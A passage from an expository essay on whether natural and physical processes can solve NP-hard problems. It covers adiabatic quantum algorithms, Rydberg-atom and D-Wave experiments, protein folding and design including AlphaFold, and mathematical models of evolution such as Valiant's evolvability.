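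4. The ground state must therefore switch from B to A along the way. All $n$ bits have to change together, and the gap at the switch is at most about $(C\lambda)^n$ for some constant $C$.

The switch happens when $\lambda$ is about $N^{-1/8}$, so for large $N$ the estimated gap is

$$\Delta_{\min} \sim e^{-cN \ln(N/N_0)}$$

with constants $c$ and $N_0$. This shrinks even faster than exponentially. Altshuler and colleagues compare the effect to Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps an electron in a small region. They believe that the argument extends to other NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT.

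Knysh and Smelyanskiy (2010), in *On the relevance of avoided crossings away from quantum critical point*, found a gap in the original argument. Even near the threshold, a satisfiable instance has about $e^{0.021N}$ solutions, which is only 8 for 100 bits but more than a billion for 1,000. The ground state late in the sweep is whichever solution the remnant favours most. If a new clause eliminates it, another solution that the remnant favours almost as much takes its place, and their difference doesn't grow with $N$. The switch then happens only at a much larger $\lambda$, where the approximation may no longer hold. They stress that this refutes a mechanism but doesn't settle the algorithm's ultimate running time. Choi (2010), in *Adiabatic Quantum Algorithms for the NP-Complete Maximum-Weight Independent Set, Exact Cover*, argues that the original argument doesn't carry over to a version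 of the algorithm that encodes exact cover differently.

Later evidence is mostly unfavourable to the method. The review *Adiabatic Quantum Computing* (2016) concludes that the gap is exponentially small for large exact cover instances with a single solution. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) points out that such instances are exponentially rare among random ones, so this doesn't settle the typical case. *The performance of the quantum adiabatic algorithm on random instances* (2012) reports an exponentially small gap for a form of random XOR-SAT, which a classical computer can solve quickly with school algebra, so the method is exponentially slower on some problems. Researchers have also constructed instances on which it is exponentially faster than simulated annealing, a classical method that imitates slow cooling, but Aaronson notes that other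 classical algorithms solve those easily.

### Rydberg atoms

Ebadi, Keesling and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Optimization of Maximum Independent Set using Rydberg Atom Arrays*, ran an adiabatic algorithm on real hardware for the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a network with no two linked. They represented each node by an atom held in place by laser light. A laser can lift an atom into a highly excited Rydberg state, but two atoms close together can't both be excited this way. If close atoms count as linked, the excited atoms form an independent set, and the laser can be set so that the lowest-energy state has as many excited atoms as possible.

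The atoms filled 80% of the points of a square grid, with links to horizontal, vertical and diagonal neighbours. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard for such networks. Across 115 random networks with 80 to 289 atoms, accuracy depended strongly on how many optimal solutions there were. To compare their device with simulated annealing, Ebadi and colleagues chose 36 hard networks with at most 80 nodes and measured hardness as

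$$\mathcal{HP} = \frac{\text{number of independent sets one node short of the maximum}}{\text{maximum size} \times \text{number of maximum sets}}$$

A high value means many near-solutions in which a search can get stuck. The time to find an optimum grew as follows:

| Method | Growth of time | If $\mathcal{HP}$ rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | $\mathcal{HP}^{1.03}$ | 115-fold |
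| Atoms, all hard networks | $\mathcal{HP}^{0.95}$ | 79-fold |
| Atoms, only networks with a large enough gap | $\mathcal{HP}^{0.63}$ | 18-fold |

The advantage over simulated annealing therefore appears only after excluding networks whose gap was too small for the length of the sweep. The researchers also had to tune the sweep to each hard network. Even the best exponent would not make the problem easy, because $\mathcal{HP}$ seems to grow exponentially with size on the hardest networks. Ebadi and colleagues say that a practical speedup over specialized classical programs would need better hardware.

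Andrist and colleagues (2023), in *Hardness of the Maximum Independent Set Problem on Unit-Disk Graphs*, then ran classical solvers on the same kind of network. Custom and commercial programs found provably optimal solutions to instances with up to thousands of nodes within minutes, on ordinary computers and without being tuned to each one. The paper's version of simulated annealing was also competitive with the quantum algorithm.

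The grid explains much of this. A $19 \times 19$ grid that is 80% full has 289 atoms. A program can go through it row by row and store the largest set found so far for each possible pattern of chosen atoms in the current row. No two neighbours can both be chosen, so a row has at most 10,946 patterns. Comparing every pattern in one row with every pattern in the next takes about 2 billion steps for the whole grid, which a computer can do in seconds. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the width of the grid, so the problem stays hard as the grid grows, but instances of this size are easy because each atom constrains only nearby atoms.

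Andrist and colleagues proposed ways to generate networks that are orders of magnitude harder for classical solvers. *Many-Body Physics with Rydberg Atoms*, a review from July 2026, still presents the 289-atom experiment as the demonstration of the idea. It also describes newer work that uses extra atoms as "wires" between distant nodes, which lets the arrays represent networks that don't fit on a grid.

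### D-Wave's 2025 claim

D-Wave sells quantum annealers, machines with thousands of superconducting qubits that carry out a fast, noisy version of the adiabatic sweep. In March 2025, Andrew King and colleagues at D-Wave and elsewhere claimed in *Science* that one of these machines had done something out of reach for classical computers. They programmed it to behave like various spin glasses, weakened the quantum part of the energy within nanoseconds, and measured how the spins were correlated afterwards. D-Wave said that the machine took minutes and that one of the world's fastest supercomputers would need nearly a million years to match it.

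That estimate assumed a particular classical method, based on matrix product states, which work well for lines of quantum spins. Within days, Joseph Tindall and colleagues replied with tensor networks, tables of numbers linked in the same pattern as the lattice, and reached comparable accuracy in two and three dimensions with modest computing power. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo simulated systems of up to 128 spins with a method related to neural networks that adjusts the parameters of a compact formula for the quantum state. D-Wave responded that neither group had covered all the lattices, sizes and quantities in its experiment. Nobody has proved that the remaining cases are hard for all classical methods.

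Whoever is right, the task was a forward problem. The machine had to reproduce what a spin glass does in a few nanoseconds, far too short a time for the glass to reach its ground state. Success would therefore not show that the machine solves NP-hard optimization problems. It would show that some physical processes are hard for classical computers to predict, which would count against Hassabis's conjecture about classical learning algorithms.

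In 2025, Humberto Munoz-Bauza and Daniel Lidar reported that a D-Wave machine's running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of a leading classical heuristic on a family of two-dimensional spin-glass optimization problems, but only for solutions with energy at least 1% above the minimum. They noted that an advantage in finding exact optima had remained elusive.

### Memcomputing

Memcomputing machines are circuits whose parts both store and process information. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017), in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, list papers by Fabio Traversa, Massimiliano Di Ventra and colleagues among continuing attempts to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and conclude that all such claims they examined rely on unphysical resources.

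Physical machines for NP-hard problems often need precision that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. One early design tackled subset sum by encoding all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ numbers in one electrical signal. Each subset contributes a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the signal, so with 100 numbers the reader would have to detect a component of relative size about $10^{-30}$ above the noise. The designers acknowledged that noise would limit this machine. Later designs are digital, and most of the evidence for them comes from simulating their equations on ordinary computers. If those simulations ran in polynomial time on every instance, they would prove that P equals NP. Good results on selected benchmarks show only that the equations are a useful heuristic.

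### Intractability as a physical principle

The failure of such proposals leads Aaronson to suggest that physicists might eventually treat the impossibility of solving NP-complete problems efficiently as a principle, similar to the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals. To show that the claim has physical content, he states it for one problem. In this version, no physical procedure can decide in general whether a network with $10^8$ nodes contains $10^7$ nodes that are all linked to one another, if it must be correct with a probability of at least 2/3 and finish within $10^{80}$ seconds as experienced by the person asking.

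The argument for the principle is that plausible ways around it have failed for physical reasons. Someone could leave a computer running on Earth and travel at nearly the speed of light, so that little time passes for them, but gaining exponentially more computing time this way takes exponentially more energy. Bennett and colleagues proved in 1994 that a quantum algorithm that only tests assignments, without using the structure of the formula, needs about $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ variables, even though quantum computers seem to try all assignments at once. This limit exists because quantum mechanics is linear, which prevents the one correct branch from growing at the expense of all the others.

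The principle would also rule out nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics, which Abrams and Lloyd showed could solve NP-complete problems if operations were free of errors. It would rule out time travel, which could also be used to solve them. A circuit could receive an assignment from the future, send it back unchanged if it satisfies a formula, and otherwise add 1 to it before sending it back. If the formula is satisfiable, the only consistent histories are those in which the circuit receives a satisfying assignment.

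A practical algorithm showing that P equals NP would refute the principle without any new physics. A device would also refute it by solving freely chosen instances of an NP-complete problem with time, energy and precision that grew only polynomially. A convincing test would use instances built from one-way functions, because the testers could plant the solutions and increase the size at will. Factoring large numbers on a quantum computer wouldn't count, since factoring is probably not NP-complete. Aaronson argues that the principle should concern NP-complete problems in particular because a fast way to invert any one-way function would be a far more radical discovery than a fast algorithm for one structured problem.

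The principle is compatible with the structure argument. Aaronson's version applies to inputs that the experimenter chooses freely, while according to the structure argument, agents rarely encounter hard inputs. If both are right, matter that reliably settles into its ground state does so because its instance of the problem is easy.

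## Proteins: a case cited on both sides

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most small proteins fold within seconds or less into one particular shape, apparently the one with the lowest energy. Yet finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in several models. Defenders of the structure argument cite the speed of folding, while the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the difficulty of the computational problem as a reason to expect slower progress from AI.

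### Levinthal's count

Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. At $10^{13}$ shapes per second, roughly the rate at which atoms vibrate, trying them all would take about $10^{27}$ years. *Finding the Lowest Free Energy Conformation of a Protein Is an NP-Hard Problem* (Unger and Moult, 1993) gives the same figure.

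As with the phone company's networks, the size of the search space doesn't show that the problem is hard. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* (Ngo and Marks, 1992) makes this point about molecules. Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated in 1992 that a small energy penalty for each wrong position, a few times $kT$, would shorten the search to a biologically reasonable time. Each amino acid could then find its place more or less independently. In real proteins, however, the best position for one amino acid depends on others that may be far away along the chain, and the hardness proofs rely on this dependence.

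### Lattice models

Unger and Moult modelled a protein as a chain on a three-dimensional grid. Each amino acid fills one cell, consecutive ones fill touching cells, and no cell holds two. Every pair contributes an energy that depends on the two types and on where the two cells lie relative to each other. They proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard by a reduction from a problem called optimal linear arrangement, which is to place $n$ items in a row of $n$ slots. Each pair of items has a cost, and the aim is to minimize the sum of cost times distance. The reduction works like this:

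1. Turn each item into an amino acid of its own type.
2. Insert $3n+2$ neutral amino acids between consecutive items, so that the chain can loop from any slot to any other without colliding with itself.
3. Let the energy of two items be their cost times their distance if they lie on one fixed line, and make it prohibitively high otherwise.

The lowest-energy shape then puts the items in the best order. For 10 items, the chain has 298 amino acids.

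This model is chemically unrealistic. It needs a new type of amino acid for every item, while life uses about 20. The energy of a pair also depends on its direction in space, as if two atoms attracted each other only along the north-south axis. Unger and Moult argue that realistic energy functions are more complicated and therefore unlikely to be easier. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the proof. A restricted problem can be easier than the general one, as Barahona's flat spin glasses are. Fraenkel (1993) proved in *Complexity of Protein Folding* that other two- and three-dimensional models, which use electrical forces, are hard.

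The hydrophobic-polar or HP model answers some of these objections. It has only two types of amino acid, H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. The energy falls by 1 for every two H's that are neighbours on the grid but not consecutive in the chain. Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the smallest interesting example, the chain HPPH:

```
H - P
    |            H - P - P - H
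H - P

energy -1        energy 0
```

Berger and Leighton's *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) model is NP-complete* (1998) proved that folding is hard on a cubic grid. *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), by Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, proved the same for a flat square grid by a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. In both proofs the energy rule is fixed and physically sensible, so only the sequence encodes the instance. But these sequences encode networks, and there is no reason to expect them in a cell.

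Ordinary HP sequences are much easier to handle. Fast algorithms are guaranteed to find at least a quarter of the maximum number of H-H contacts on the square grid and three-eighths on the cubic one. *The Protein Structure Prediction Problem* (Backofen, 2001) instead looks for the exact optimum, using a lower bound on the energy to discard partial solutions, as programs for the travelling salesman problem do. Later programs of this kind find provably optimal shapes for many chains of more than 100 amino acids. Some of the ease of folding may therefore not be due to evolution.

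Unger and Moult concluded that either evolution kept only protein sequences whose lowest-energy shape is easy to reach, or the route a chain takes determines its final shape, which need not have the lowest energy. A computer can simulate folding by calculating the forces on every atom at very short intervals, and nature gains only a polynomial speedup by moving all the atoms at once. If every possible chain quickly reached its lowest-energy shape, simulation would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. This reasoning is sound for their model, but applying it to real proteins assumes that the problem is also NP-hard in real chemistry.

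### Minimal frustration and the folding funnel

In 1987, Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes used the theory of spin glasses to suggest what might distinguish natural sequences. Like a spin glass, a chain with a random sequence is frustrated, so it gets stuck in one of many very different shapes with nearly the same low energy. They proposed that natural proteins are minimally frustrated, meaning that their native shape, the one they have in a living cell, satisfies most of the attractions between amino acids at once.

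Later researchers pictured this as a funnel. Its height represents energy, and its width at any height represents the number of shapes with that energy. As a chain forms more of the correct contacts, its energy falls and fewer shapes remain open to it, until only the native shape is left. Bumps on the walls represent traps.

A simple version of the theory gives each misfolded shape a random energy. Let $E_{trap}$ be the lowest of these energies and $E_N$ the energy of the native shape, both measured from the average. Then

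$$\frac{E_N}{E_{trap}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T_f}{T_g} + \frac{T_g}{T_f}\right)$$

Here $T_f$ is the temperature below which the native shape is stable, and $T_g$ is the temperature below which the chain gets stuck in traps. A chain folds well if $T_f$ is well above $T_g$, because between those temperatures it can escape from traps and still stay in its native shape. In 1995, Wolynes and his colleagues estimated that $T_f/T_g$ is about 1.6 for small proteins. By the formula above, this ratio means the native shape needs to be only 11% deeper than the deepest trap.

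Unger and Moult describe how evolution could produce such a gap. The functional shape may at first be only a local energy minimum. Mutations that destabilize it damage the protein's function, so selection removes them. Selection does not preserve the lower-energy competing shape, so random mutations gradually raise its energy until the functional shape has the lowest energy. This gives step 3 of the structure argument a specific mechanism, which most general appeals to natural processes lack.

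Large proteins also tend to consist of domains, parts that fold more or less independently. Titin, a muscle protein with more than 30,000 amino acids, is mostly a string of domains of about 100 amino acids each. If domains don't get larger, folding time needn't grow exponentially with the length of the protein. Domains may themselves fold in smaller pieces. Unger and Moult cite an estimate that a fragment of up to about 16 amino acids could try all its shapes. If each amino acid has three possible positions, a fragment of 16 has 43 million shapes, and trying them all would take about 4 microseconds. The shapes that such fragments tend to take could then guide how the rest of the chain folds.

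Simulations provide direct evidence that small natural proteins are easy in the forward direction. When Fraenkel wrote, simulating one nanosecond took about 150 hours, so simulating the one second a protein may take to fold would have taken about 17 million years. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built computer to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids for long enough to see them fold. The chains reached shapes close to the experimental ones, although the program had only a model of the forces between atoms and no information about related proteins.

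### Random sequences, trapped proteins and prions

If selection makes proteins foldable, random sequences should fold worse than natural ones. In 1994, Alan Davidson and Robert Sauer tested chains of 80 to 100 amino acids, made mostly of random combinations of three kinds of amino acid. Bacteria produced about 5% of them in easily detectable amounts. The three chains the researchers purified all had considerable regular structure, and one unfolded abruptly when conditions changed, as natural proteins do. But all three were hard to dissolve, and choosing chains that the bacteria produced well had already favoured those that fold. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about $6 \times 10^{12}$ random chains for ones that bind ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and estimated that about one in $10^{11}$ does.

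These experiments suggest that partial structure is common among random chains and that useful shapes are rare. Testing the structure argument would require knowing how often a random chain reaches its lowest-energy state. The experiments don't show this, and finding out would take a separate calculation for each chain.

Natural proteins also sometimes fail to reach their lowest-energy state. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, folds with the help of an extra segment of its own chain, which it later cuts off. David Agard's group reported in 1998 that folding would take about 1,800 years without the segment, and that the finished enzyme is less stable than the unfolded chain. High energy barriers keep it from unfolding. The enzyme is an exception to the rule that selection makes the functional shape the lowest in energy, and it shows that evolution can get around a hard instance by supplying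 a helper. Cells also contain chaperones, proteins that help others fold.

Prions, the infectious proteins behind mad cow disease, are another exception. The normal prion protein can change into a form that clumps together and converts other copies. Experiments from 2001 indicate that the protein chain reaches the normal form fastest, but that the clumped form is more stable. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, an article on a Fudan University website, notes that clumps of misfolded proteins are also hallmarks of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Protein folding is therefore good evidence that nature reliably reaches certain useful states, but weaker evidence that it finds global minima.

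### The 2013 LessWrong exchange

Both sides of the dispute appeared in a 2013 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, about a report by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on how fast AI might improve itself. A commenter suggested that the speed would depend on how quickly AI could solve NP-complete problems, apparently including protein folding. Yudkowsky answered that protein folding can't be NP-hard, because physics isn't known to solve NP-hard problems and folding involves no new physics. He applied the same argument to everything that has ever happened on Earth, including the evolution of enzymes and human thought.

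Taken literally, this claim is a category mistake, as other commenters pointed out, because NP-hardness doesn't apply to single events. Taranovsky (2006) had already given a better version in *constructivism and physics (reply to Gordeew)*, on a mailing list for logicians. He wrote that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, but that a quantum computer should be able to simulate what the protein physically does, and that the shape the protein reaches is "generally but not always" the lowest in energy.

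One reply to Yudkowsky was that nature needs only some instances to be easy. Cells don't use proteins that take too long to fold, but an AI designing arbitrary proteins might run into the hard instances. Another reply was that a designer faces the inverse problem of finding a protein that produces a desired effect. Yudkowsky responded that evolution had produced ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, without solving any hard instances, and asked why building something better would require solving them.

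A commenter then suggested that folding might behave like a secure hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without computing it. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, evolution could never have improved proteins through point mutations, which change one amino acid at a time. Changing one character of a hash function's input gives an unrelated output, so a mutated protein would be no more likely to work than a random chain of amino acids.

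This is a strong argument against the hash hypothesis, but it doesn't show that protein design is easy. A problem can be much easier than breaking a secure hash and still be hard. One participant's example was the travelling salesman problem. Genetic algorithms find shorter and shorter tours by mutating and combining earlier ones, but finding the shortest tour is still NP-hard. Evolution's success shows that paths of small improvements connect some working proteins. How far such paths reach depends on the fitness landscape, the map from genotypes to reproductive success.

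### AlphaFold

The best evidence on predicting natural proteins comes from CASP, a blind test that John Moult, co-author of the 1993 hardness proof, founded with Krzysztof Fidelis in 1994. Every two years, research groups predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Progress had largely stalled by 2014. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbones of the test proteins with a median error of 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's median error was 2.8. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a researcher's account written that week, describes DeepMind's previous entry as still within the usual expectations of academic progress.

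AlphaFold 2 doesn't work from the sequence alone:

1. It searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous.
3. A neural network combines these hints with patterns learned from known structures and produces coordinates for the atoms.

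Related sequences make a protein's structure easier to predict by adding evidence about it. DeepMind reported that accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improved little beyond about 100. Collecting them takes care because similar sequences sometimes come from similar selection pressures instead of common ancestry, as a protein researcher explained in an interview with Owl Posting.

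Results are worse for orphan proteins, which have few or no known relatives. Meta's ESMFold, released in 2022, replaces the alignment with a language model trained on tens of millions of protein sequences. On proteins from the 2020 test it scored 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. Another alignment-free program, RGN2, did better on average than AlphaFold 2 on orphans. But such models also learn from natural sequences, and a 2024 study led by Sergey Ovchinnikov found that they mostly store statistics about which short segments evolved together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, relies less on alignments but still uses them.

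The training data are also relevant to the question of hardness, because AlphaFold learned from proteins that already fold in nature and whose structures experimenters had spent decades determining. *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024) traces this work to John Kendrew and Max Perutz in the 1950s.

### Designing new proteins

A designer starts with a shape or function and needs a sequence. If the backbone's shape is given, she chooses an amino acid and an orientation $r_i$ for each position $i$ so as to minimize

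$$E = \sum_i E_i(r_i) + \sum_{i<j} E_{ij}(r_i, r_j)$$

The first sum measures how well each choice fits the backbone, and the second how well the choices fit each other. The problem resembles a spin glass whose spins have many possible values. There are about $10^{130}$ sequences of 100 amino acids. Pierce and Winfree (2002) proved in *Protein Design is NP-hard* that the problem is NP-hard, and remarked that biologists in the field had "never doubted the seriousness" of the algorithmic challenge.

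In practice, a protein designer needs only a sequence that works, not the best one. Related natural proteins often share a shape even though most of their amino acids differ, so many sequences fit a given shape. But a low energy in the desired shape isn't enough, because the chain may have an even lower energy in another shape.

Success rates have risen quickly, at least for proteins that must bind to a chosen target. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory reported an energy-based method and tested many thousands of designs per target. The same laboratory's RFdiffusion (2023) generates backbones with a neural network. DeepMind's AlphaProteo followed in 2024, and BindCraft, from a group led by Bruno Correia and Martin Pacesa, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Chai Discovery reported results in 2025 for antibodies, which are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops.

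| Method | Share of tested designs that bound their target |
|---|---|
| Energy-based design, 2022 | under 1% |
| RFdiffusion | 19% |
| AlphaProteo | 9% to 88%, depending on the target |
| BindCraft | 10% to 100%, average 46% |
| Chai-2 (antibodies) | about 16% |

The groups used different targets and different thresholds for binding, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The figures for AlphaProteo and Chai-2 also come from the companies that built them. AlphaProteo produced no binder for one of its eight targets, the inflammation protein TNF-alpha. Binding is also less demanding than speeding up a chemical reaction, which requires several atoms in exactly the right places. Still, although the underlying optimization problem remains NP-hard, a laboratory that once needed thousands of attempts may now need a few dozen.

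### Did AlphaFold learn only evolution's leftovers?

Yudkowsky has said that AlphaFold 2 confirmed his prediction, made by 2008, that superintelligent AI would solve protein folding, and that this took much less than superintelligence. When someone objected that AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins, he agreed that the full problem was unsolved, because nobody could enter a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it in a living system.

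In 2025 the LessWrong user milanrosko published a critique of his reasoning. It argued that evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, so its success doesn't show that an algorithm with limited resources can do the same. Life uses only a few thousand families of protein shapes, and their sequences are a tiny, regular part of all possible sequences. The critique described AlphaFold's parameters as a long table of hints about this part, and concluded that a program specialized for it must fail outside it. In replies, milanrosko said the argument rests on the variety of possible sequences, and that NP-hardness was only a convenient way to put it. One commenter objected that the evolved part could be enlarged in many ways without any theorem showing that the larger problem is intractable.

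Designed proteins allow a test because evolution never selected them. In 2021, a team from Baker's laboratory started from random sequences and changed them step by step until a structure-prediction network trained on natural proteins predicted their shapes with confidence. The resulting sequences did not resemble natural ones. The team made 129 of these proteins, and 27 formed stable single molecules whose measurements matched the predicted type of structure. The team determined the full structures of three of the 27, and they closely matched the predictions. The same laboratory had already built a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, using an energy function instead of a neural network.

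So the claim that such programs must fail outside the evolved region is false. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 without nearly all examples of certain structural elements, and it still predicted them surprisingly well. But other tests support a weaker form of the critique. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues found in 2024 that AlphaFold captured only one of seven proteins outside its training data that switch between two shapes, and that some of its successes on others came from memorized structures. In another study, AlphaFold 2 predicted the normal shape for mutants that experiments had shown to be misfolded, so it can fail even one amino acid away from a natural protein.

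Designed proteins are also a favourable test. Designers pick sequences on which the network is confident, and their proteins are often more regular and more stable than natural ones. Baker's laboratory found that screening designs with AlphaFold 2 raised the success rate nearly tenfold. Like evolution, designers keep the sequences that fold well, so their success shows that the set of sequences with easily predicted structures extends beyond natural proteins, but not how far.

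## Evolution: models of adaptive search and laboratory measurements

Hassabis expects living things to be learnable because selection shaped them, and Yudkowsky inferred from enzymes and ribosomes that building good machinery doesn't require solving hard instances. Both inferences depend on how hard evolution's search was. Biologists picture the search as a climb on a fitness landscape, where neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation and a peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. Estimates of the search time from these models range from a few hundred rounds of mutation to far longer than the age of the universe, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how genes affect one another.

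### Keeping the letters that are right

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answered the old objection that life has not existed long enough for random mutations to produce it. They treated the genome as a word of $L$ letters, with $K$ possible letters at each position. In each round, every wrong letter changes at random, and selection keeps any letter that comes out right. For $L = 20{,}000$ and $K = 40$, the expected number of wrong letters after $r$ rounds is at most

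$$20{,}000 \cdot \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^r$$

The expected number of wrong letters falls to 1 after about 391 rounds, close to $40 \ln 20{,}000$, and the last letter is right after about 414 rounds on average. If each round had to produce the whole word at once, the search would take about $40^{20{,}000}$ rounds, a number with more than 32,000 digits.

The 40 comes from the odds of improving a gene. Wilf and Ewens estimate that a population with a million births a year gets about 250 new mutations in each gene every year. If one in 10,000 of these is beneficial, a given gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of improving each year. A round is therefore a year, and the model replaces all 20,000 genes in about four centuries. This is far too fast, because a beneficial mutation needs many generations to spread and, as Wilf and Ewens acknowledge, often disappears by chance before it does. Correcting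 for both would make the estimate much longer, but not exponential in $L$.

The assumption that letters are independent matters much more. In the model, a right letter helps whatever the other letters are. Suppose instead that letters help only in blocks, so that selection keeps a block when all its letters are right and otherwise keeps nothing. A block of $b$ letters then behaves like one letter from an alphabet of size $40^b$:

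| Letters that must be right together | Approximate number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 900 million |
| 10 | $9 \times 10^{16}$ |

Selection operates in every row of this table, but it makes the search fast only if small changes bring rewards of their own.

### Searching where selection gives no guidance

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long a population takes to discover a new function if selection favors no sequence over another until the function begins to work. Before that point, the fitness landscape is flat, and the population drifts at random through the possible sequences.

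Drift tends to move a population away from any particular sequence. Take a sequence of 1,000 positions with two possible letters each, and suppose that 100 of them differ from the target. Nine out of ten random mutations then hit a correct position and make it wrong. The population therefore tends to drift until about 500 positions are wrong, as they are in nearly all sequences. With the four letters of DNA, the number is about 750. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected search time is exponential in the length of the sequence unless the region of working sequences extends that far from its centre. This holds even if the search starts a few mutations outside the region, because most searches drift away from it. Bacteria have had fewer than $10^{14}$ generations since life began, so an exponential search over a long gene would not have finished. Searching with many independent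 populations doesn't make the time polynomial, and recombination, the mixing of genes between individuals, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the length.

Their solution is a "regeneration process", in which gene duplication or a similar event keeps producing new copies of a sequence that is only $k$ mutations from the target. In the two-letter example with $k = 3$, the chance of going straight to the target is

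$$\frac{3}{1000} \cdot \frac{2}{1000} \cdot \frac{1}{1000} = 6 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one in 170 million. Most attempts fail, but the number needed grows only as $L^k$, which is polynomial for a fixed $k$. The television auction had a similar advantage, since each new question was one change away from a problem that already had a solution.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Wilke, 2014), the biologist Claus Wilke pointed out that the exponential time comes from the assumption of wide, flat valleys, and that mathematicians can construct landscapes with any search time from logarithmic to exponential. He called the regeneration result a tautology, on which evolution succeeds on landscapes structured so that it can succeed. This isn't quite fair, because the result also holds on a flat landscape with no selection. But it does assume that the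 starting sequence is close to the target, and Wilke is right that only measurements can show how often this is so. He cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which is evidence that some new functions are close to sequences that had no function.

### Valiant's definition of what can evolve

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition that doesn't depend on a particular landscape. It treats evolution as a restricted way of learning from experience:

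1. An organism carries a rule $r$ that gives a response, $+1$ or $-1$, to each situation $x$. For example, it makes an enzyme or doesn't.
2. Each situation has an ideal response $f(x)$. The organism's performance is the average of $f(x)\,r(x)$ over the situations it meets, which is 1 if it always responds ideally and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss.
3. Mutation produces a polynomial number of variants of $r$.
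4. Each variant lives through a polynomial number of situations, which gives an estimate of its performance.
5. If some variants perform noticeably better than $r$, one of them takes over. If none does, a variant that performs about equally well takes over.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some way of mutating rules leads, with high probability, to nearly perfect performance within a polynomial number of generations. The same way of mutating rules must work for every function in the class and from every starting rule.

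Suppose an organism should make an enzyme only if signals A and B are both present, and each signal is present half the time, independently of the others. An organism that responds to an irrelevant signal C is right 50% of the time. If a mutation makes it respond to A instead, it is right 75% of the time, and if another mutation adds B, it is always right. Each mutation brings an improvement that selection can act on. Valiant showed that functions of this type, which require several signals to be present together, are evolvable when all combinations of signals are equally common.

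Now suppose the organism should make the enzyme if exactly one of A and B is present. An organism that responds only to A, only to B or only to C is correct half the time, so a partly correct rule does no better than chance. If the right rule depends on two of 100 signals, there are only 4,950 pairs to try, and a population may find the right one by luck. If the rule depends on whether an odd number of signals from a hidden set of any size is present, there are $2^{100}$ possible sets. These rules are called parity functions, and they are not evolvable.

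The proof for parity functions follows from an equivalence that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008. As *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains, a class of functions is evolvable exactly when a fast algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner chooses a function $\varphi(x)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives an estimate of the average of $\varphi(x) f(x)$, accurate to within some tolerance, without ever seeing an individual situation with its ideal response.

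A learner can easily imitate evolution by asking for the performance of each variant, since an organism's performance is itself a correlation between its rule and the ideal function. To show the converse, that evolution can imitate such a learner, Feldman constructed rules whose mutations test whether a chosen correlation lies above a threshold. Repeating the test with different thresholds narrows down the value, and about ten tests suffice for an accuracy of one part in a thousand.

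Correlations contain almost no information about a parity function. For any $\varphi$, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions sum to at most 1, so no more than 10,000 of them can have a correlation above 0.01. With 100 signals there are about $10^{30}$ parity functions, and a query that returns roughly zero rules out at most 10,000, so finding the right one this way can take about $10^{26}$ queries. But given a little over 100 situations with their ideal responses, a program can find the function by solving linear equations, just as it can solve XOR-SAT. Evolution in Valiant's sense is therefore weaker than ordinary computation, since it can't exploit some structure that simple algebra can.

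Later results defined more precisely what can evolve. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) presents a large class of new evolution algorithms that are monotone, meaning performance never falls. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that change slowly over time. Feldman proved in 2011 that even functions that require several signals together are not evolvable if the situations may follow any distribution. Whether such a function can evolve depends partly on the environment.

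Feldman's equivalence is the best theoretical support for Hassabis's step from "evolved" to "learnable". If organisms acquired their functions as Valiant describes, a fast program could learn those functions too. But the program would need data on the ideal responses in the same kinds of situations that the organisms faced, and biologists rarely have this data. Valiant's definition also requires evolution to succeed for every function in a class, from every starting point, whereas in nature it only had to produce the functions that organisms have. A parity function of three signals, for example, may well have evolved by luck.

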